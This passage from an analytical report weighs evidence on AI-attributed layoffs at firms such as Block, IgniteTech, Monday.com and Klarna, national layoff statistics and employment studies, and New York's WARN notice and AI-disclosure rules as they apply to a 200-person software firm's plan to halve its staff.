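Globant has gone further than EPAM in changing how it charges, and its sales have fallen. Its third-quarter revenue in 2026 was $611 million, down 1% from a year earlier, according to *Globant Posts $611.14 Million in Q3 Revenue as Sales Fall 1%* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Globant Cuts Its 2026 Guidance as AI Fears Hit IT Demand* (Caldero, 2026) reports that in August the company cut its revenue forecast for the year and its shares dropped about 14%. That was a week after the news of Glob.AI, too soon for the new pricing to have helped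 or hurt. But the subscription had been on sale for over a year and had not been enough to keep revenue growing.

Recent revenue at Endava, a London company, is poor evidence for either argument until the company publishes corrected accounts. Endava has told investors not to rely on its results for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Endava Expects Fiscal 2026 Restatement After Missing Annual Report Deadline* (2026). The company would otherwise seem an ideal test. Nolan and colleagues note that its hourly work was declining, that 24% of its revenue depended on outcomes and that it said its AI method could raise productivity five to ten times.

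Fejes's account of EPAM's North American clients may be the most useful evidence for a small firm. He said they were buying less manual testing, user experience design and JavaScript front-end work, and more AI-led modernization, but the old work was disappearing faster than the new work arrived. He also blamed EPAM's own sales operation, so AI was not the only cause. EPAM's "AI-native" revenue was growing by at least 10% a quarter, but it was only about $160 million, or 11% of the total, so a 1.3% fall in the rest would offset a quarter of 10% growth. Fejes did not expect meaningful revenue from several large AI-related deals, all still unsigned, until the first half of 2027.

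A firm of 200 could face the same gap with much less money to cover it. Suppose its output per person doubles, and the elasticity is 0.5 for the first two years and 1 after that, once clients have had time to plan new projects. The firm would need 141 people for two years and then 200 again. If 15% of staff leave each year, a hiring freeze alone would reduce its staff to about 145 by the end of those two years. It would pay some idle staff in the meantime, but it would avoid the expense of dismissing people it might soon want back.

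## What happened at other firms that cut staff and cited AI

Several companies have already cut or replaced a large part of their staff and cited AI as a reason. Their experience helps in judging Spathis's forecast only if AI was the reason people left. An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that the employer attributes to AI, whether or not AI was the cause. The term covers cuts at firms whose AI agents already do the work, firms whose chief executives expect that they soon will, and firms that would rather spend their payroll on AI.

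A reader can ask the same questions about each case:

- What did the firm announce, and how many people left?
- Which roles went, and who or what does that work now?
- What reason did the firm give, and has it kept to it?
- What else was going on, such as falling sales, earlier overhiring, a merger or a lost contract?
- What happened afterwards to output and revenue, and did the firm hire again for the same roles?

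The roles cut are usually the best clue to whether AI took over the work. If it did, the firm should be able to name the tasks. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) similarly argues that a plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't identify the work being redesigned.

### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, is the closest match to Spathis's forecast in scale. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would go from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reported that he attributed the cut to AI. The title slightly overstates the cut, which was about 40%.

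Block had been using its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. The chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that developer productivity had improved since September and gave a figure of 40% per engineer. Estrada's wording leaves it unclear whether the engineers' output or their use of AI tools rose by that much.

Suppose the 40% gain was in output per person, and that it applied to everyone at Block, not only the engineers. Block expected gross profit to grow 18% in 2026. If its work grew at the same rate, it would have needed about 8,400 of its 10,000 people. To manage with 6,000, it would have needed output per person to rise 97%. Even under these favorable assumptions, the gains Block had seen by February did not justify a cut of that size. Mason reported in *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff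 in AI bet* that the company described the cut as a bet on how AI would change labor productivity, which fits these figures better than the idea that AI had already taken over the work.

Ahuja also pointed to gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and $1 million in 2025. She expected about $2 million in 2026. Most of that last doubling would come from having fewer employees. Dismissing 40% of a company's staff immediately raises gross profit per employee by 67%, even if nobody who stays works any differently. The expected 18% growth in gross profit accounts for the rest.

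The main alternative explanation is that Block had hired too many people. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Mason adds that the company's share price had lagged. Dorsey conceded that Block "over-hired during COVID" but said this could not explain the whole cut.

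Futurism quotes Dan Dolev, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, who thought most of Block's job cuts were probably not due to AI. Jason Karsh, a former Block employee, called them "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume". Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the wider suspicion that companies use AI to make ordinary cost cutting look like progress.

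Overhiring probably explains some of Block's 4,000 job cuts, but not all. By early 2026, the company had already shrunk by well over 2,000 people from its peak, and its gross profit per employee was twice the 2019 level. The profit figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Block's lending was growing fast and a company can lend more money without hiring many more people.

### What followed at Block

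Block reported in its May letter to shareholders, part of its *Form 8-K* (2026), that by mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to the company's live code as in January. If 40% of the engineers had left, total changes would still have risen by half.

Code changes are a poor guide to finished work, however. If 40% of Block's engineers left and the rest each made only 1.3 times as many releases, the increase Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, the company would make 22% fewer releases than before. Block's average number of code changes per engineer would also rise if the engineers who left had made the fewest.

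Block's figures on faults are more persuasive, because faults might have risen if the company had dismissed people whose work still needed doing. Instead, the rate of incidents after a code change was more than 40% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and it kept falling in the two months after the layoffs. In early April, AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes. Builderbot, another of Block's own agents, was making 15% of all changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to put them into use. Block also credits a general push for reliability, so AI may not account for all of the improvement.

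Revenue held up as well. Gross profit grew 24% in the last quarter before the cut and 27% in the first quarter of 2026. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports 22% growth in the third quarter. The layoffs did no obvious harm to sales in the first seven months, but they can't be credited with growth that was just as fast before them.

Block's profit is harder to interpret. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and some other costs, rose from $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $923 million a year later. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes almost all of the rise to Cash App's lending.

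The accounts suggest that lower costs also played a part in it. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and losses on loans and other receivables rose by about $240 million, which explains about $340 million of the $443 million gain in adjusted operating income. The remaining $100 million or so must have come from lower spending elsewhere, including almost $80 million from product development.

Product development spending fell only 11%, even though Block cut more than 40% of its staff. Block may have kept most of its engineers and made deeper cuts elsewhere, or it may have spent part of the savings on AI and higher pay. 商傳媒 treats lower spending and higher gross profit together as a sign that AI is doing the work of former staff. That is possible, but growth in Cash App's lending would produce the same combination.

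Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that by mid-March Block had rehired only about four of the people it laid off, in engineering, recruiting and other departments. One of them said their layoff had been a clerical error.

In February, Dorsey had argued for one large cut, saying that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. On November 4, however, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, Baller Alert reports, citing Business Insider. Block did not disclose how many. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. In its message to staff, Block referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI by name.

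Block's experience makes it plausible that a company can lose 40% of its staff and keep growing for a while. But Block earns its money from payments and loans, and customers keep repaying their loans after the engineers who worked on the app leave. A custom software firm that bills by the hour loses some revenue with each departure unless it changes how it charges.

Cutting staff also costs money before it saves any. Block spent $495 million on its restructuring through September, or roughly $120,000 for each job cut. It expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year, which would recover the cost in about seven months. Its severance in February included 20 weeks of base pay. The invented firm in the previous section has 200 people, who each cost $56,000 a year. Paying 100 of them for 20 weeks would take about $2.2 million, more than three quarters of the firm's old annual profit.

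### IgniteTech

IgniteTech, a business software company, replaced nearly 80% of its staff between early 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. This is a larger share than Spathis had in mind, but the employees left because they resisted using AI, not because it was doing their work (Lichtenberg, 2025, *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*).

Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of IgniteTech, decided that everything at the company would revolve around AI. On Mondays, staff in every department could work only on AI projects, not on customer calls or budgets. The company spent 20% of its payroll on training. Some employees refused outright, and technical staff resisted more than marketing and sales staff, often because of what they thought the tools couldn't do. Vaughan dismissed those who refused and recruited "AI innovation specialists" for every function.

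According to Vaughan's own figures, IgniteTech finished 2024 with earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization of nearly 75% of revenue, and could build a new product ready for customers in as little as four days. Lichtenberg gives no earlier margin for comparison. IgniteTech also bought another software company, Khoros, which makes its later revenue and headcount harder to interpret.

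IgniteTech's case offers little evidence on whether half a staff can do all the work, because the company refilled the jobs and its headcount was still growing in early 2026. It does suggest that a chief executive who plans around AI should find out whether his developers will use it. METR's trials suggest that developers' reluctance to use AI was a bigger problem in 2023 than it is now, since by 2026 many refused to work without it. Vaughan said he would do the same again but did not recommend it to others.

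### Monday.com

Monday.com, an Israeli company that sells project management software, announced on July 22, 2026 that it would cut about 20% of its workforce, or about 620 people. Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, wrote that "this decision was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI" (quoted in Kovar, 2026, *‘Painful Decision’*).

Zinman attributed the cuts to a change in what the company sells. Over nine months, it had moved from software that helps customers manage their work to AI agents that do some of the work for them. He wanted fewer layers of management, and he wanted salespeople to work more closely with customers. The company planned to reinvest most of the savings in staff, products and AI, and to keep hiring in some areas.

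So AI was a reason for the cut, but a different one from the reason Spathis gave. Monday.com reorganized because its market had changed, and by Zinman's account it would have done so even if its developers had not become faster. Zinman's denial calls for some caution, since the company wants the remaining 80% to adopt AI and so has good reason to assure them that their colleagues had not lost their jobs to AI. But its plan to keep hiring and reinvest the savings fits what he said.

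Ability Ops, a much smaller firm in the same article, has more in common with Xogito. The Maryland firm has 13 employees and sets up Monday.com's software for clients. Its president, Tyler Manee, told Kovar that his staff used to build demonstrations by hand and could now generate one in an hour from the transcript of a client call. He thought AI got them about 80% of the way and did not think it could replace his people. His estimate is only an impression, but he sells work to clients and has no layoff to justify.

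### Klarna's contractors

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is often cited as an example of a firm that went too far with AI and reversed course. Joshua Wöhle, chief executive of the training company Mindstone, did so when he compared it unfavorably with Ikea. In the usual version of the story, Klarna dismissed customer support staff, replaced them with AI and then had to rehire.

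Klarna disputes most of this. It told Lichtenberg that it had laid nobody off, because outside contractors run its customer service and it pays them by the amount of work. When it introduced an AI assistant, the work fell from the equivalent of about 3,000 full-time agents to 2,300, and the contractors moved the other 700 to different clients. The workload later fell to the equivalent of 2,200 agents as the assistant took on harder questions. According to Klarna, its contractor had rehired just two people, for a trial that combined AI with highly trained staff.

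If Klarna's figures are right, there was hardly any reversal. Klarna would also be a clearer case of AI replacing labor than Block, because it can name the work, the tool that took it over and the number of people needed before and after. But the figures come from a company defending its reputation, and Wöhle has an opposing interest because Mindstone earns money by training existing employees.

Klarna's contractors may be a more useful comparison for Xogito than Klarna itself. Klarna kept the saving from AI, while the firms that supplied its human agents lost 27% of the work and had to find other clients for their staff. As a custom software firm, Xogito is also an outside supplier and could lose work if its clients start using AI themselves.

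### Altera Digital Health

Altera Digital Health, which supplies software and IT support to hospitals, is laying off 133 people in Melville, a few miles from Xogito's office in Plainview. The layoffs begin on December 31, 2026 and should end by March 31. Someone who knew only that a Long Island technology company was cutting jobs in late 2026 might assume that AI was the reason.

*133 workers to lose jobs at Long Island health IT company* (Ocasio, 2026) reports that Altera's filing with the state gave "contract expiration" as the reason for the layoffs. That phrase could conceal almost any reason, but the loss of a contract with Northwell Health is a plausible one. Altera grew out of the hospital business of Allscripts. In 2023, Northwell, the largest private employer in New York State, announced a $1.2 billion modernization that would replace its patient record systems, including Allscripts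 software, with systems from Epic, a competitor. Ocasio does not say that the expired contract was Northwell's, and Altera did not comment. Still, nothing in the record supports counting these 133 layoffs as AI-attributed.

### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

The best-known national totals of job cuts attributed to AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. *Human Resources Director* points out that the firm does not independently check what caused each cut.

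The figures below combine several monthly reports. Total cuts and AI counts for January to July 2026 both come from Human Resources Director. For November 2026 and the year to date, total cuts come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and AI counts come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The 2025 figures come from BenefitsPRO (2025). The row for August to October is the year-to-date figures minus those for the other months.

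| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Cuts attributed to AI rose 160% in a year, to 142,393, but their share of all cuts more than quadrupled. The share rose faster because the total fell by 41%. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been 12%. Much of the fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped 92%, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794. Excluding government, the total fell by nearly a quarter.

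The count also varies widely from month to month. Employers attributed an average of about 16,000 cuts a month to AI through July, fewer than 3,000 a month from August to October, and almost 21,000 in November. The count fell in August even though the AI tools on sale had not become worse. A few large announcements can move the total, and many companies make them when they report results or set budgets.

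One company's plan probably accounts for a large part of the job cuts announced in November. Procter & Gamble said that month that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. 中财网 describes the plan as one to use automation, and if Challenger classed it under AI, it may also account for most of the cuts attributed to AI that month. However, the workers could leave at any time over the next four years, and the company could change its mind.

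The count leaves out other cuts. Attrition and decisions not to hire, such as Paul Trapani's at PassTech, involve no announcement. A private firm of 200 people could lay off a few dozen without making a statement that outsiders would notice.

Even a public announcement can be hard to classify. Monday.com cut 620 jobs to suit its AI strategy but denied that AI had replaced the workers, so a reader could reasonably attribute the cuts to either AI or restructuring.

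### Why employers overstate or hide AI's part

Investors may reward a company that says AI has made it more efficient. Block's shares rose almost 20% after it announced the layoffs, though it reported strong results on the same day. Crediting AI for layoffs also sounds better than admitting that managers hired too many people. A company that sells AI has a further reason to credit it, because its own smaller workforce helps advertise the product. In November, Block introduced Builderlab, a platform that offers other businesses the kind of AI tools it had built for itself.

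Employers also have reasons to hide AI's part. Remaining staff may stop cooperating if they think they are training their replacements. Customers may worry about quality, and politicians may take an interest. New York also asks employers about AI on its layoff forms. Block cited AI to investors in February but didn't mention it in its November message to the staff it was laying off. This doesn't prove that AI caused the November cuts, but a count based on what employers say could classify the two rounds differently.

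Nobody knows which tendency is stronger. Both may sometimes apply to the same cut, with the chief executive telling investors one thing and the personnel department telling staff another. A claim that AI caused a cut is more believable if it comes with details of the work, as at Klarna, and less so if the only evidence is higher profit per employee.

### Predictions and what followed

In the World Economic Forum's January 2025 survey, 41% of employers expected to cut staff by 2030 because of AI. This figure does not support a forecast as large as Spathis's, because it counts a company that expects to lose 1% of its staff the same as one that expects to lose half. Employers may also change their plans several times before 2030.

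In February 2026, Dorsey predicted that most companies would make cuts similar to Block's within a year. Nine months later, the prediction looks very unlikely to come true. Blumenfeld reports that US employers had announced 41% fewer cuts than in the same months of 2025 and that their hiring plans were up 36%. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and it would be many times higher if most companies had dismissed 40% of their staff.

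Spathis's April 2025 forecast had no deadline, so it can't fail in the same way. But some of the same caution applies, because both men based their predictions about what AI would allow on tools they were enthusiastic about.

More kinds of employers are citing AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how their work gets done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. If employers carry out those long-term plans, 2026 may turn out to have been an early year for AI layoffs. Alternatively, firms that would have cut staff anyway may be citing AI because technology companies made it a respectable reason.

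### What the employment data show

Employment statistics count people at work, so they don't depend on what employers choose to say. But they don't record why a job disappeared, so researchers compare "exposed" occupations, in which AI could do many of the tasks, with occupations in which it could do few.

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement across the workforce. This large gap would make sense if agents are taking over beginners' tasks, but the comparison can't completely separate AI from other influences on the same occupations. Software companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped.

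The Banque de France, the French central bank, found a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the bank's October 2026 study found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true for several years if firms keep their current staff and hire fewer beginners.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had fallen, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI, such as a weak economy, must therefore explain at least part of the decline in Canada, and it may explain part of the decline in France and the United States.

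The findings of these studies are closer to the view of Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, than to Dorsey's. She told Human Resources Director that stories of AI replacing large numbers of workers did not match the labor data. 中财网 summarizes recent research similarly but adds that large companies lay off relatively more people after they adopt AI, and that the effect is stronger for early-career workers.

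None of these averages rules out a large cut at one firm. If a tenth of software firms halved their staff and the others each grew by 6%, total employment would hardly change. But the averages make it less likely that halving staff has become normal, so a chief executive who plans to do it has more need to explain why his firm is different.

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, more than any other industry. That was up 16% in a year when the national total fell, which supports the view that software work is more exposed than most. But the category also includes hardware makers and large internet companies, and its cuts in November were 44% lower than a year earlier. At EPAM, which builds software to order, headcount barely changed in the six months to March 2026.

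If firms adjust mostly by hiring fewer beginners, the number of employed developers could stay steady for some time while entering the trade becomes much harder. Xogito could also shrink by hiring fewer beginners, without announcing any layoffs.

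## New York's layoff rules and what the record shows about Xogito

New York requires larger employers to give 90 days' warning of a mass layoff. The warning is called a WARN notice, after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, and the state publishes the notices it receives. If Xogito had employed all 200 of its people in Plainview and laid off 100 of them at once, it would have had to file one. But a firm can halve its staff without having to file a notice, depending on where its people work and how they leave.

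### When an employer has to give notice

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 860-A*, the law applies only to a business with 50 or more employees, not counting part-timers, or with 50 or more who together work at least 2,000 hours a week. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) report in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that the state Labor Department words the test more narrowly, as 50 or more full-time employees in New York State. The statute's definition does not include the words "in New York", which matters for a firm with most of its staff elsewhere.

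"Part-time" employees also include anyone who has worked for the employer for less than six of the past 12 months, so a full-time developer hired in the spring may not count toward the 50 in the summer. She is still entitled to notice if she loses her job in a mass layoff.

A mass layoff is one in which at least 25 employees at a single site, making up at least 33% of the staff there, lose their jobs within 30 days. If 250 or more lose their jobs, the percentage doesn't matter. Resignations, retirements and dismissals for cause don't count.

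When an employer shuts a whole site or an "operating unit" within it, the law treats this as a plant closing if at least 25 people lose their jobs, whatever percentage of the staff they are. Federal rules define an operating unit broadly enough to include a distinct work function. If New York reads the term the same way, a firm of 200 that gave all its testing to AI agents and dismissed its 25 testers would owe them notice, even though they were 12.5% of the staff.

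An employer can't avoid the rules just by splitting a layoff into small rounds. *Section 860-E* of the same law adds together job losses at one site within any 90 days, unless the employer shows that the losses had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the law.

If the cut is large enough, the employer must give written notice to the affected employees and their representatives at least 90 days ahead. *Section 860-B* (2021) also requires notice to the Labor Department, the local workforce board, local government, the school district and whoever provides emergency services to the site. If people leave in stages, each group gets a full 90 days' notice.

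### Remote staff and contractors

The New York State Department of Labor (2023) revised its rules partly to deal with remote work. Jones Day's *Amended New York WARN Regulations Now in Effect* (2023) explains that the new version, which came out on June 21, 2023, covers people who work remotely but are "based" at an employment site, and counts them toward the 50-employee threshold.

The amendments don't define "based", so it is hard to tell which employees count at Xogito, which describes itself as fully remote. A developer in Queens who reports to the Plainview office probably counts. It is much less clear whether a developer in Argentina would, even if her assignments came from Plainview.

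Contractors have no right to notice if they are self-employed or if another company employs and pays them. If 100 of the 200 people Spathis mentioned were such contractors, he could have let all their contracts run out without filing anything.

The rules allow shorter notice when the cause was sudden and outside the employer's control, such as a main client unexpectedly canceling a major contract, which could easily happen to a custom software firm. But the employer has to prove this to the state labor commissioner. A chief executive who had told a newspaper that AI would let him halve his staff could hardly claim that the same cut was unforeseeable.

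### Penalties, and how federal law differs

Under *Section 860-G*, an employer that fails to give notice owes each employee back pay and benefits for the period of the violation, up to 60 days. The limit is lower for employees who had worked there for less than 120 days. At the invented firm where each person costs $56,000 a year, the bill for 100 people would be about $920,000.

An employer that fails to notify the Labor Department can face an additional civil penalty of up to $500 a day. According to FindLaw's *LAB § 860-h. Civil penalty*, the employer avoids that penalty if it pays its employees what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. Neither the commissioner nor a court can stop the layoff.

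Keeping 100 people on the payroll for the full 90 days would cost about $1.4 million. If the firm had no work for them, breaking the law could be cheaper than obeying it, counting pay alone. But the firm would also risk a lawsuit and having to pay the employees' legal fees. The Department can also tell public bodies vetting contractors about a violation, which would worry a firm that sells to government agencies.

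Federal law has higher thresholds and a shorter notice period. eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) covers employers with 100 or more employees, again excluding part-timers. It defines a mass layoff as at least 50 job losses that make up at least 33% of a site's staff, or at least 500 job losses regardless of the share. The 60-day federal notice period runs at the same time as New York's 90-day period.

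The US Department of Labor can explain the federal layoff rules but cannot enforce them, so employees, unions or local governments have to sue. In New York, by contrast, the labor commissioner can investigate an employer, hold a hearing and order it to pay.

### Cutting 200 people to 100

The table applies both laws to an invented firm of 200. Except where it mentions contractors, everyone is a full-time employee who has been there for at least six months.

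| How the firm reaches 100 | New York notice | Federal notice |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 in Plainview, 100 laid off on one day | Yes, 90 days | Yes, 60 days |
| All in Plainview, 50 laid off, then 50 more four months later | Second round only | Second round only |
| All in Plainview, 65 laid off, then 35 more four months later | No, unless a unit closes and 25 lose their jobs | No, unless a unit closes and 50 lose their jobs |
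| 30 in New York and 170 abroad, half of each group laid off | Probably not | No |
| 30 in New York and 170 abroad, all 30 New Yorkers and 70 others laid off | Depends on whether staff abroad count toward the 50 | No |
| All in Plainview, 100 leave by attrition | No | No |
| 100 employees and 100 self-employed contractors, only the contractors go | No | No |

If all 100 people left on March 31, 2027, the firm would have to give notice by December 31, 2026, so the public would know about the cut three months before it took effect.

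The second and third rows differ because the firm measures each round against the staff it has at the time. Fifty people are 25% of 200, which is too few to count as a mass layoff. After they leave, another 50 are just over 33% of the remaining 150, so the second round requires notice. If the firm lets 65 people go and then 35, the rounds are 32.5% and 26% of the staff. Both are below the threshold, and the four-month gap is too long for them to count together under the law. A firm could therefore lay off half its staff within half a year without leaving a public record.

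With 30 people in New York and the other 170 abroad, the firm falls below the Labor Department's threshold of 50 employees in the state. Under the statute's wording, the 170 might count toward the 50, but laying off 15 New Yorkers still would not be a mass layoff, because the minimum is 25. That conclusion would change if the state treated staff abroad as based in Plainview. Laying off all 30 is a harder case, and the firm would need a lawyer to say which reading applies. Federal law doesn't cover foreign sites, but it counts US workers there toward its threshold of 100 employees.

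A firm does not have to give notice of attrition, however many people leave, because neither law counts voluntary departures or retirements as job losses. A firm with 200 employees could also keep them all and cut everyone's hours by exactly half without giving notice, because a reduction in hours counts only if it is more than 50% in every month for six months.

### The question about automation

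Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file a WARN notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in her State of the State address that January. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) describes New York as the first state to ask it. Employers that answer yes tick a box and name the technology.

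No employer is known to have ticked the automation box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had filed notices by February 2026, and none had cited automation. In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) again reported more than 160 companies and no ticked boxes. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), published in Newsweek on December 3, also reported that no company had ticked the box.

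The later reports may add less evidence than they seem to. The number of companies was the same in May as in February, although employers presumably kept filing, and Giella refers to "the year since New York made the change", which ended in March 2026. So the count of zero is well supported for roughly the first year. The place to check whether it still held in December is the Labor Department's online WARN dashboard, which lists the notices.

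One explanation is that AI has not yet caused mass layoffs in New York. The other reasons employers gave in their notices, such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy or relocation, may be true. AI's effects may also be too small or too gradual to require notice under the WARN rules. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a nurses' union blamed AI for 12 layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. By themselves, 12 layoffs are too few to require notice.

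The other explanation is that some employers cut jobs because of AI but left the box blank. They may think the question is optional because, as National Law Review points out, the legislature never wrote it into the WARN law, though Gutstein and Uddin call it mandatory. The instructions may also leave employers unsure whether AI has to be the only cause, or whether a chatbot counts as "automation". Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will be only a formality without clear guidance.

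If AI had been a cause of layoffs at one in 20 of the companies, the chance that none of the 160 would have had anything to report would be about 1 in 3,700. At one in 100, it would be about one in five. So either AI was a rare cause of these layoffs or some employers didn't report it. Nationally, employers attributed 5% of announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, so some underreporting seems likely. But that figure is a share of jobs, and the share of companies may have been much smaller.

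Employers also have a reason to be more careful on the form than when a chief executive credits AI in an interview, because whoever signs a WARN notice must attest that it is truthful. If Xogito had filed a notice for the cut that Spathis described, it would have had to tick the box or explain why the reason had changed.

Other states have gone further. Giella reports that California has amended its WARN law to require notice, starting in July 2027, when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and that the state will publish quarterly totals. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 ties WARN notices to whether AI played a part in the layoffs. A remote firm may have staff in several states, so the location of Xogito's office in Plainview doesn't by itself determine which rules apply.

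### The AI Labor Information Act

In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act (S.8706/A.9581), which would also cover cuts too slow or too small to require a WARN notice. The vote was 38–22 in the Senate and 105–35 in the Assembly, according to Whittaker (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) reported final passage on June 4.

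A covered business would report to the Labor Department by March 1 each year on the previous calendar year. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026), the business would estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many had lost hours, how many it had hired or given more hours, and how many positions it had chosen not to refill because of AI. It would also describe how it uses AI and how people oversee it.

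The part about unfilled positions would matter most for a plan like Spathis's. A firm that went from 200 people to 100 by attrition would file no WARN notice, but it would have to report the jobs it left empty because of AI. Paul Trapani's decision to avoid new hires at PassTech might still go unreported, because nobody had held those jobs before.

The bill also avoids one ambiguity in the WARN question because it covers changes due "in full or in part" to AI, as Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains. But employers would still have to estimate the figures themselves. If a tester resigned, for example, the firm may not know whether it would have hired a replacement without AI.

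Thompson Coburn describes a covered business as one that does business in New York and employs more than 50 people, or any publicly traded company. By that description, a firm with 30 people in New York and 170 abroad would have to report. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 employees, according to National Law Review, so a firm that cut its staff from 200 to exactly 100 would no longer have had to report. The first report would be due on March 1, 2027. A business that failed to report would have 90 days to correct the failure, and fines could reach $500 a day.

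The bill still needs Hochul's signature. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that its sponsors and labor leaders called on her in August to sign it, and that lawmakers were still pressing her in September. She has until the end of 2026 to decide and can negotiate changes first, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required warnings that chatbots may be inaccurate. She called that bill inflexible and thought it might violate free-speech protections, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The veto is weak evidence of how she will act on a bill about workplace reporting. As of December 5, 2026, no confirmation had surfaced that she had signed or vetoed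 the AI Labor Information Act.

Another bill, the proposed "automation displacement protection act", would go much further. National Law Review also describes this bill, which would require notice when AI eliminates positions or cuts total working time by at least 25% within 12 months. Employers would have to identify the tasks they were automating and the AI supplier, and give affected staff a 90-day transition, with continued work or pay, or retraining. The 12-month period could cover the two rounds of 65 and 35 layoffs that fall outside the present rules.

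### Xogito since April 2025

Since the Newsday article, no press report of a WARN notice from Xogito has surfaced, nor has any further statement by Spathis about the cut or any headcount published by the company.

The lack of a known notice is only weak evidence that the firm did not shrink. It makes a sudden layoff of 100 employees based in Plainview less likely, but not attrition, expired contracts or layoffs abroad, which are at least as plausible for a remote firm with clients on three continents.

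One sales directory estimated that Xogito had about 94 employees in February 2026. Compared with the 200 reported in Newsday, that would be a fall of 53% in ten months, almost exactly what Spathis forecast. But the estimate alone doesn't show that he carried out the plan.

But the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same people. The 200 came from a newspaper interview and may include contractors. Sales directories often estimate headcount from online profiles, which miss people who have no profile or who list themselves as freelancers. Suppose Xogito had 110 employees and 90 contractors throughout. Spathis could truthfully have said 200 people in 2025, and a directory that found most of the employees could have estimated 94 in 2026, even though nobody had left.

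An earlier estimate from the same directory would help, because any errors in its method would probably be similar in both years, but none has surfaced. If the directory had also shown about 94 people in early 2025, the apparent cut would disappear, while a figure of 190 would make a large cut look much more likely.

Other directories list Xogito as having 51 to 200 employees, a range too wide to show whether the firm still has 200 people or has cut to 100.

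Several records could settle the matter:

- **Payroll returns.** Employers in New York file quarterly returns that give the number of employees in each month. Xogito's returns for early 2025 and late 2026 would show any change in its New York payroll. They are not public, so the company would have to release them.
- **Contractor and foreign payroll records.** These would cover the people missing from the New York returns, and would show whether the 200 included them. They would also reveal whether Xogito had replaced employees with contractors.
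- **Retirement plan filings.** If Xogito has a retirement plan for its US employees, its annual federal filing, Form 5500, should be public and give the number of participants at the start and end of the year. It would miss contractors and most staff abroad.
- **The state's WARN notices since April 2025.** A notice from Xogito would give its full-time and part-time headcount in New York and at each affected site, along with the number of people losing their jobs.
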